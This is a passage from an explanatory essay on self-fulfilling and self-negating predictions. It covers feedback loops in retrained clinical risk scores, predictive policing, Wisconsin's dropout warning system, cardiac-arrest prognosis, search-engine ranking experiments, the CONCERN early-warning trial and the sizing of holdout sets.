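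- They can leave a random group of patients without a score and fit new models only to that group.

The random group is the simplest remedy, but its members lose the benefit of the score. Suppose the hospital in the table withholds scores from a tenth of its patients. Half of these patients have the bad outcome, so the fitted score stays at 50% and the rate among everyone else stays at 3.8%. Overall, 8.4% of patients have the bad outcome, compared with 3.8% if everyone received the original score and 21% on average under repeated retraining. Withholding scores is a real ethical problem, but in this example repeated retraining without the group leads to more bad outcomes.

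In a section that did not go through peer review, Liley and colleagues consider keeping every old score in use and adding new ones. Doctors would treat patients according to the first score, then treat them again according to a second score that estimates the remaining risk. This brings everyone to the same level of risk under restrictive conditions, whatever the cost of the treatment, but the scores change chaotically under other conditions.

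In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models in randomised trials and predicting each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, as van Amsterdam and colleagues do. They acknowledge that trials are expensive and that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. A cheaper check is to measure how often doctors follow the model's advice. If they follow it closely and the model seems to overestimate risk, the advice may be preventing the outcomes the model predicted.

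### Patrols that follow their own records

In predictive policing, a model can distort the data it is trained on without changing how much crime there is. Police find more crime where they patrol, the model is retrained on their records, and its predictions lead police back to the same areas.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

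The researchers then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold forecasts to police departments, for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In this run, the patrols did not affect the records. To add feedback, they increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between targeted and other areas.

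Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because an independent survey of drug use was available. She adds, correctly, that the feedback result does not depend on the survey estimates, though it does depend on the 20%.

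Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the corresponding area, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the initial records and early luck. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should receive about 52% of the patrols but eventually receives all of them. Leaving chance aside, though, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would need hundreds of billions of recorded crimes before B received 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the initial records would matter more than the one-point difference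 in crime rates.

The runaway is faster when the crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, removing 1% of the balls from the urn each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it received nearly all of them. Crimes that residents report can limit the error, because they enter the records wherever the police are. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn equations give the busier area about 60% of patrols, slightly more than it should receive. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but the researchers cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

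Their correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police patrol the area. Suppose that the police spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on 10% of days in each. Their records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If they keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, they expect to keep nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In general, if p is A's share of patrols, the expected numbers of records kept are in the ratio

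p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p) : (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p.

The patrol shares cancel out, leaving the ratio of the true crime rates, but the police discard 82 of their 100 records. Giving each record less weight where patrols are frequent would also remove the effect of the patrol shares, without discarding any records.

The correction changes only the model's input, so it also works when the model's internal workings are secret. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the correction. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the right values.

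### The assumed response

Lum and Isaac chose the 20% increase to represent officers who look for more arrests while on patrol; they did not measure it. The Markup (2021) points out that their study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews were rare because the companies had not released their data. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, patrols never deter crime. If they did, a heavily patrolled area could produce fewer records, and the feedback might weaken or reverse.

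In medicine, researchers also have to assume whether doctors respond to a higher predicted risk by giving more treatment or less. Liley and colleagues assume that doctors give more, so retraining tends to remove a justified warning. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which doctors give less, as in the radiotherapy case. Doctors withhold a potentially life-saving treatment from certain transplant patients whose predicted chance of survival is 9%, and retraining lowers the prediction to 0%.

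Both results follow from their assumed rules, and a hospital may have some doctors who follow one set of rules and some who follow the other. Simulations can therefore prove that retraining is unsafe if people respond to scores in a particular way, and can test a remedy under the same assumption. They cannot show how strongly real doctors or police officers react to a score.

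## What studies of deployed systems have found

Researchers have to study systems already in use to learn how strongly people react to real predictions. Because they can't observe what would have happened without the model, they need a substitute for comparison, such as pupils who narrowly missed a warning label or patients in a country where doctors rarely withdraw life support. How much a study can establish depends largely on how good this substitute is.

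### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, family income and facts about the school. Staff could look up the scores online, and the state advised them to prioritize pupils labelled "high risk" so that they would graduate on time despite the forecast.

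Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 pupils. It ranked them well, with nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduating on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, below an earlier estimate of 0.86. Helping the pupils most at risk to graduate would lower the AUC, but the gap could also exist because the earlier estimate was too high.

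The scores were badly calibrated. Among White pupils with a score of about 35%, about 80% graduated. Non-White pupils who graduated at the same rate had scores closer to 60%. Successful help would also make the scores look too pessimistic, but to explain these gaps it would have had to raise graduation by about 45 points among the White pupils and 20 among the non-White pupils, far more than any effect the researchers found. Because of this difference in scores, a school that helped pupils in order from the lowest score upwards would reach White pupils before non-White pupils with the same chance of graduating.

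Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation by using the cut-offs between the labels, a method that can work even when a model is deterministic. The system added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each score and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was still below 78.5%. The researchers compared pupils whose adjusted scores were within one point of this cut-off, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

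| Comparison at the cut-off | Pupils | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk instead of moderate | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate risk instead of low | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm. The researchers note that a 75% interval for the larger estimate excludes zero. This is weak evidence, because a quarter of such intervals would exclude zero even if the label had no effect.

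The researchers' checks support the design. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. The size of the effect is less certain. Halving the range of scores around the cut-off raised the estimate for the high-risk label to 5.7 points, and doubling the range lowered it to 2.4. For girls alone, the estimate was about zero. All these estimates have wide intervals that include zero.

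### What the cut-off cannot show

As with the bank's risk labels, a regression discontinuity applies only to people near the threshold. A pupil with a score of 40% has no near-identical counterpart with a different label, because everyone with that score is labelled high risk. Help might do more for this pupil than for a borderline one, or it might do nothing because the pupil's difficulties are too great. The high-risk comparison includes less than 1% of the pupils in the study.

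The comparison also doesn't show what Wisconsin would have been like without the system, because pupils on both sides of the cut-off had scores and labels. In an invented example, 85% of borderline pupils would graduate if counsellors divided their time evenly. The labels lead counsellors to move time from moderate-risk pupils to high-risk ones, so the moderate-risk graduation rate falls to 82.5% and the high-risk rate rises to 87.5%. The regression would estimate that the label raises graduation by five percentage points, although the system had produced no extra graduates. The regression would also miss any benefit from the scores if counsellors used them and ignored the labels, because graduation rates wouldn't jump at the cut-off.

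*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded to the scores. About two thirds of districts logged in each year between 2018 and 2021, but without data on what schools did next, the study can't show whether pupils received help that didn't work or hardly any help at all.

Perdomo and colleagues also used Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' method to test whether past predictions help to forecast outcomes once the features are known. The state trained a new model every year, so pupils with the same features could get different scores in different years. Adding the system's predictions to a model of graduation raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This could mean that the predictions had no effect, or that the yearly models were too similar to reveal one.

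Annual retraining gradually removed pre-deployment data from the training set. Each model learned from the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes were known. For the model used in 2020–21, these were the eighth-grade classes of 2011–12 to 2015–16, and scores were available for the last three. If the help had worked well, later models would have underestimated the risk to pupils like those who received it, as in the influenza parable. If the effect was as small as the estimates suggest, this distortion would also be small.

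Comparing the system with a simpler model may matter more to a state deciding what to pay for. The researchers trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated for the full model and 68% for the simpler one. They argue that help would produce about as many extra graduates in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve. This is plausible, but it depends on the same help raising the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups, which these data can't test. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools.

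Randomised trials come closer to showing what happens without any such system. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, and about half the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence but did no better on the other outcomes measured, including suspensions and low grades. A year is too short to show the full effect on graduation.

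Wisconsin has since switched its system off. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the data ceased to be available on 12 October 2023, and the department is evaluating the future of its early warning systems. Pupils who were in eighth grade that autumn are due to graduate in 2028. Comparing their graduation rate with that of earlier classes would require allowing for the pandemic, and these pupils may already have had scores in earlier grades.

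### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors use reflexes, brain scans, electrical recordings and blood tests to predict whether a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest will recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A wrong prediction may then go undetected, whereas a Wisconsin pupil with a poor forecast could still graduate and show that it was wrong. Predictions for coma patients generally come from guidelines and clinical judgement instead of a trained model, but they affect the data as a model's predictions would.

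Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family make this decision. They think the decision can be highly reasonable, but point out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a certain warning sign, those patients all die and the sign appears never to be wrong, even if one in ten would have woken with continued treatment. This is an extreme case of the harmful self-fulfilling prophecy that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

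Early withdrawal of treatment is the most worrying case. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, but according to the University of Florida's *Hibernation as a path to recovery* (2023), more than 2,000 people a year in the United States die after doctors, expecting a poor neurological outcome, withdraw treatment sooner. Many of these patients would have died or remained unconscious anyway, so the figure is not an estimate of preventable deaths.

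### Where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

Data from a country where treatment normally continues can substitute for the missing outcomes. In *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, Youn, Park and colleagues (2022) tested a European guideline on a Korean registry of 1,373 patients, only 12 of whom had life support withdrawn. Under the guideline, doctors predict a poor outcome if at least two tests give bad results. Earlier studies had found that its predecessor never predicted a poor outcome for a patient who went on to have a good one, but in those studies doctors could withdraw treatment from patients with a poor prognosis.

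The Korean analysis covered 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day. Six months later, 108 of them were living independently. The important errors are test results that predicted a poor outcome for any of these 108 patients, because elsewhere such results could have led doctors to end their treatment.

| Test | Bad result among tested patients who recovered | Highest error rate compatible with the data (95% interval) |
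|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 0 of 71 | 5.1% |
| No cortical response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 18 | 18.5% |
| Highly abnormal brain waves (EEG) | 0 of 43 | 8.2% |
| High level of a nerve-damage marker in the blood | 3 of 56 | 14.9% |
| Widespread brain swelling on CT | 9 of 99 | 16.6% |
| Widespread damage on diffusion MRI | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Guideline, using tests in combination | 0 of 108 | 3.4% |

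The guideline produced no such errors, although it identified only 58% of the patients who did badly. Its lack of errors is much better evidence than the same result would be in a hospital that withdraws treatment, because these patients had a real chance to recover despite a poor prognosis. A doctor who relied only on brain swelling on CT would have given a poor prognosis to nine of the 99 scanned patients who went on to recover, an error that withdrawing treatment could have hidden.

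An observed error rate of zero is less reassuring when few of the patients who recovered had the test. All 18 recovered patients who were tested for a response to nerve stimulation had one, but with so few patients, the test's true error rate could be almost one in five. Doctors who expect a bad outcome may also treat a patient less intensively without formally withdrawing treatment, which would make the tests look more accurate than they are. The figures apply in other countries only if the patients and their care are similar enough.

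In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed patients in Germany, where withdrawal of treatment is more common. The patients had been in a coma for at least three days, and the study excluded those whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks. Of the remaining 101 patients, 33 had a good outcome after a year. None of the 33 had two or more bad results at their last tests within 14 days.

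Single early tests were less reliable. In the first week, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in five of 29 tested patients who later did well. At the last test within two weeks, they were absent in only one of 33. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because of the early result, a temporary sign would have looked permanent. Waiting may also matter in Korea, where *Late Awakening Is Common in Settings Without Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2022) found that patients often wake late.

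The German study's weakness is that the patients who continued treatment were a selected group. Goetze and colleagues compared them with 39 patients whom they had excluded because their treatment was withdrawn early. The excluded patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients with poor outcomes, and did not resemble those of patients who recovered, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered. However, this comparison relies on the same tests whose accuracy is in question, and Goetze and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy.

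Doctors don't always follow the guideline, so it may be accurate even though some patients die because of a mistaken prognosis. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in another German group of patients, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate. The Korean results don't support such decisions.

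### How many might have recovered

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the missing outcomes rather than looking for similar patients elsewhere. The study covered 2,391 patients treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were observed to do badly. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain.

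The rate of good outcomes was 26% if all 1,431 patients who died would have done badly, but it could have been 86% if all of them would have recovered. The observed outcomes cannot narrow this range without an assumption about those patients.

Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed the scans and recordings for each case. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

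| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | Every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64% that the paper emphasises is the share of patients to whom at least one expert gave a 1% or greater chance of recovery, not the share who would have recovered. It would tend to rise with the number of experts asked, and the typical estimate was below 1%. If each estimate is taken at the bottom of its band in the table, the most pessimistic estimates for each patient imply at least six recoveries among the 1,431 patients, and the most optimistic imply at least 37. The true numbers could be considerably higher, because the bands are wide and the top one has no upper limit.

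Only 867 of the patients in this group died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis.

There is some evidence that the experts could recognise a good prognosis. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and concealed the outcome from the experts. The median estimate for these patients was a better than even chance of recovery, and no expert put the chance at 25% or lower. But these were the easier cases, since their doctors had continued treatment. Nobody has outcomes against which to check the estimates for the patients who died. The experts knew that these patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where a poor prognosis often leads to withdrawal of treatment. Their pessimism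 could itself result from the feedback that Elmer and colleagues wanted to measure.

A statistician can treat the withdrawal of treatment as the end of observation, as a medical study does when a patient moves away. A death after withdrawal then does not count as confirming the prognosis. But this method assumes that patients whose treatment was withdrawn had the same prospects as patients with similar records whose treatment continued. That assumption fails if doctors acted on something they saw at the bedside and did not record.

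### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks high. A sepsis alert prompts doctors to do more for a patient, whereas withdrawing life support means doing less. It is hard to tell what the software has predicted from what the doctors have already noticed.

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics. If a sepsis prediction model uses these orders, or the results that follow from them, its score will rise because of the doctor's suspicion. The model could then predict no better than chance before anyone acted and still have a high AUC over the whole hospital stay. An evaluation should therefore count only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion.

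Measuring a model's accuracy is easiest before deployment, when the model can run without showing its scores to anyone. Once staff respond to its alerts, successful treatment can lower the measured accuracy of a good model, as in the heart-attack example.

Comparing deaths before and after deployment avoids this problem but introduces others. Suppose that 12% of patients diagnosed with sepsis at a hospital die in the year before it introduces alerts, and 10% die in the year after. If better care had already been lowering the death rate by one percentage point a year, only half of the improvement could be due to the alerts.

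If 12 of 100 diagnosed patients died before a hospital introduced software alerts, and mortality then fell to 10%, the alerts may not have prevented any deaths. They may have led doctors to diagnose 20 additional mild cases that would previously have gone unrecorded. If all 20 patients would have survived anyway, there are still 12 deaths, but among 120 patients, which is 10%. Counting deaths among all admissions would remove this effect, and comparison with a similar hospital without alerts could show whether mortality was already changing. Neither method would separate the effect of the software from that of staff training introduced at the same time.

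### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

In one case from financial markets, people recorded the outcome before the prediction came into use. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that market prices moved towards the formula as traders adopted it, and away from it after the stock market crash of October 1987. Perdomo places MacKenzie's work in the line of research on self-fulfilling predictions that began with Merton.

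Suppose an option trades at $5 and the formula values it at $4. Traders who trust the formula will sell the option and use shares to protect themselves against price movements. Their selling pushes the price towards $4. If traders use the formula with enough money, market prices will come to match its values.

Prices recorded before the formula was deployed show that the market did not always match it as closely as it did just before the crash. An analyst who had only the later prices might conclude that the formula described how markets had valued options all along.

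But as with the bank's old loans, a change over time may have other causes. The new options market was also becoming larger and more competitive. The formula assumes that traders can buy and sell freely at no cost, so cheaper trading could have brought prices closer to the formula's even if nobody had used it. Confidence in the formula may also have helped the market grow, which makes the two influences harder to separate.

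The meaning of the effect is also disputed. MacKenzie argues that the formula helped create the pattern of prices that seemed to confirm it. A defender of the formula could accept that its adoption moved prices but argue that it did so by correcting traders' mistakes, which would also fit the timing.

Traders kept using the Black-Scholes formula after the 1987 crash, but option prices no longer matched it as well, so widespread use was not enough to make it accurate. The formula also can't have been a complete account of what options are worth. It assumes that share prices move continuously and with constant volatility, and after the crash, options that protected against a large fall cost more than it implied. Some of the selling in 1987 came from investors using portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the same theory that involved selling as prices fell. To the extent that this selling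 deepened the crash, use of the theory helped make the formula less accurate.

A market in which traders had never used the formula would make a better comparison than the early Chicago prices alone. If prices in that market had also moved towards the formula's values as trading became cheaper, the formula's adoption would explain less of the change in Chicago.

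## Experiments on live platforms and services

Comparisons between Korean and German hospitals, or between options trading in 1973 and 1987, always allow other explanations because the hospitals and market conditions differ. Randomisation removes most of these explanations by comparing similar people at the same time. For example, a bank can hide its model's scores for a random half of today's applicants. This compares the model with unaided lending if loan officers set those applicants' interest rates, or with another model if that model scores them.

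Outsiders have found ways to run experiments on live platforms, although they usually can't make a platform randomise anything. They have also found a definition of what these experiments should measure.

### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a group of people by switching from its present system to another available one. In symbols,

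P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every person u in the group U. Here z(u) is the person's data under the present system, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the models it could deploy, and E averages over chance.

In this invented example, a video service has four viewers. The table gives the hours of political videos each viewer would watch per week under the current ranking and two alternatives.

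| Viewer | Present ranking | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average size of the change | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Change in the average | – | +0.5 | +1.0 |

If these are the only alternatives, the service's performative power is 1.5 hours. An experiment would give a lower figure because nobody can observe Ben under two rankings at once. A researcher who randomly assigned many such viewers to the present ranking or to ranking B would learn only that ranking B raises average viewing by one hour. Ben's decrease cancels part of the others' increase, so the experimental result is a lower bound on the power.

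Effects on different groups can cancel completely. In the coin example, changing the model raises one group's default rate by as much as it lowers the other's, so a bank that randomised between two models would find a difference only if it compared the groups separately.

An investigator can measure a lower bound on power without knowing what the platform is trying to maximise or having the whole distribution map. Power is a maximum over all available actions, so the effect of any one of them is a lower bound. If a test of ranking A finds an effect of half an hour, power is at least half an hour, whether the service wants more viewing, more advertising revenue or happier customers.

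A lower bound can show that a platform is powerful but not that it is weak, because some untested action might have a much larger effect. Power also doesn't measure harm, because the distance has no sign. A service that could persuade people to exercise two more hours a week has the same power as one that could persuade them to exercise two hours less.

Showing that a firm had little power, P, would limit how much it could gain by steering. Let L bound how fast the loss changes as the data change. Deploying any available model then changes its average loss by at most LP compared with its loss on current data. The model that fits current data best might do worse by LP once deployed, and another model might do better by LP, so the other model's performative risk could be lower by at most 2LP. Hardt and colleagues prove such a bound and conclude that a firm with little power can do little better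 than ordinary learning. In their theoretical model of a market, a monopolist that personalises its decisions has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because customers would leave.

### Rearranging search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a lower bound on the performative power of Google and Bing without the companies' help. Their question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its list of results and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. The damage to rivals depends on how much the layout of the page affects what people click.

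The researchers wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which participants installed in Chrome. Each time a participant searched, the extension did the following:

1. It hid the page before the results appeared.
2. It chose at random between the original layout and, on Google, six altered ones. Three of these swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The others hid shopping boxes or advertisements, in one case with a swap as well.
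3. It showed the page after about 40 milliseconds, a delay too short to notice.
4. It recorded the position of the result that the participant clicked, but not the search terms or the website.

A participant who repeated a search got the same layout again, so the results did not visibly jump around.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably, leaving 45,625. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

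Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Its share fell by 44%, although neither the website nor its relevance to the search had changed. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On the 3% of searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the top result received 66% fewer clicks in second place on a page with boxes and advertisements than in first place on a page without them.

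Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable, at least when the alternative is to reorder results in the same way for everyone. A search engine that ranked results by past clicks would therefore keep its existing order, even if that order had been wrong to begin with. Google's order was not arbitrary, though, because its top result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. The random swaps made it possible to separate the effects of relevance and position, which are mixed together in click records from a single ranking.

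Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the participants, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, and the 45,625 clicks came from only 85 people, so they are not independent observations. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places, which gives the finding some support beyond this sample.

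The analysis also assumes that the layout of one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next, so the researchers made only small changes. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. The effect of a large or lasting change in the ranking is therefore harder to measure than that of a small one, though it may matter more.

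### A warning score on hospital wards

Clicks are easy to count but are a poor measure of whether people are better off. Hospitals can randomise a prediction tool and count deaths. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial of a score that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Nurses who are worried about a patient take extra measurements and write more notes. The model uses this pattern to compute the score, which the whole care team sees as a green, yellow or red icon.

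The model had an average AUC of 0.95 on past records. As the radiotherapy example showed, using a model with a high AUC can help or harm patients, so the researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, half to display the score for a year and half to go without it.

Cluster randomisation assigns whole units rather than individual patients, so staff don't see a score for one patient and none for the patient in the next bed. But patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so each additional patient adds less information. If m is the number of patients per unit and r is the correlation between their outcomes, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. This trial had about 823 hospital stays per unit. With a correlation of 0.01 (an invented figure), its 60,893 stays would carry about as much information as 6,600 independent ones. The trial's analysis allowed for clustering.

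| | Units with the score | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

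According to NEJM Journal Watch, there was one fewer death for every 250 patients. The preprint gives the reduction in length of stay as 11.2%, but its averages and ratio imply about 8.6%. The trial has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*.

The analysis followed patients only until their first bad event, so a death after a transfer to intensive care seems not to count as a death in the table. A score that got dying patients into intensive care sooner could therefore appear to save them. Judging by the crude counts, this is probably not the main explanation for the difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the units with the score would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers. Even if every additional transfer had ended in death, those deaths would account for less than half of the difference.

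The model's developers had trained it to predict a combined outcome that included death and transfer to intensive care. In the trial, displaying the score made transfers more common and deaths rarer, so its warnings were self-fulfilling for transfers and self-negating for deaths. A hospital that monitored only how well the score predicted "deterioration" would combine the two effects.

A high AUC does not predict results like these. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand of a sepsis alert whose model had an AUC of 0.93. The alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but shortened the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46. Other evaluations have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation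 of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes one study of sepsis monitoring that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. None of the five studies of mortality in *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found a statistically significant difference, though small studies can easily miss a real one. The CONCERN trial is therefore good evidence about one score in four American hospitals, but not much evidence about warning scores in general.

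### Effects that both groups share

An experiment can detect only differences between its groups. If the model also changes the control group, the comparison leaves that change out.

In the CONCERN trial, patients often moved between units with and without the score. The researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift. If a warning in one unit led to early treatment and the patient then recovered in a usual-care unit, the usual-care figures would look better and the measured benefit would shrink.

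An experiment that randomises individual users can miss a service's entire effect. In an invented example, all drivers take the main road into a city and the trip takes 40 minutes. A navigation service then directs a random half of them to a side road, after which both roads take 30 minutes. Drivers with and without the service have the same travel time, so the experiment shows no effect, although the service has saved everyone ten minutes. A researcher would have to randomise entire cities to detect the saving.

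Even without such spillovers, an experiment on an established system measures changes from a state that the system has already shaped. The participants in the search experiment had probably used Google for years and learned to trust its top result, and websites had long competed for places in its ranking. Swapping two results therefore can't show what people would read if no search engine had ever ranked the web, or how they would behave if Google's ranking became worse and they stopped trusting it.

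The same happens at a bank that starts randomising its scores only after using them for ten years, if the scores have shaped its loan officers' own judgement. The rates below are invented.

| | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Applicants with a score today | 75% |
| Applicants whose score the bank hides today | 73% |
| The same applicants, had the bank never deployed a model | 65% |

The experiment shows that the scores cause two extra defaults per hundred applicants. Compared with a world without the model, they cause ten, but eight of these occur in both groups, so subtracting one group's default rate from the other's removes them. A larger sample would make the estimate of two more precise but no closer to ten. Two is still the right figure for a bank deciding whether to hide its scores tomorrow, at least until the officers' habits change, but not for judging the effects of ten years of scoring,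 some of which may be irreversible.

A trial at launch avoids most of this problem because staff in the control group have not yet worked with the model. But its results become outdated, so an owner who wants to keep measuring the effect has to leave some people unexposed for as long as the model is in use.

### The cost of leaving people out

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large such a group should be. They develop Liley and colleagues' proposal to fit each new version of a medical score only to patients who had no score, called a "holdout set". The total cost, which could be the number of people who fall ill, is

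ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, and k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score. The average cost for a patient with a score is k₂(n), which falls as n rises because the model learns from more data. A larger holdout set therefore gives the other patients more accurate scores but leaves more people without one.

In a simple case, k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfect score and a measures how much a small training set hurts. The total cost is then lowest at

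n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

If 3% of patients fall ill without a score, 2% fall ill with a perfectly accurate one, a is 1 and there are 400,000 patients, the best holdout size is about 6,300, or 1.6% of patients. With four times as many patients, the best size doubles, so the share held out falls to 0.8%. A large health system can therefore keep a holdout set with less harm per patient than a small one.

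Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best size for the hold-out group is 10,271, or about 2.6%. An alternative method gives 13,313, with almost the same total number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size hardly matters. The women held out would have between 17 and 32 more cases than if they had received the score, depending on which of the paper's two estimates of the rate without a score is used. If nobody had the score, there would be roughly 600 to 1,200 more cases. These numbers are rough, partly because the researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training data.

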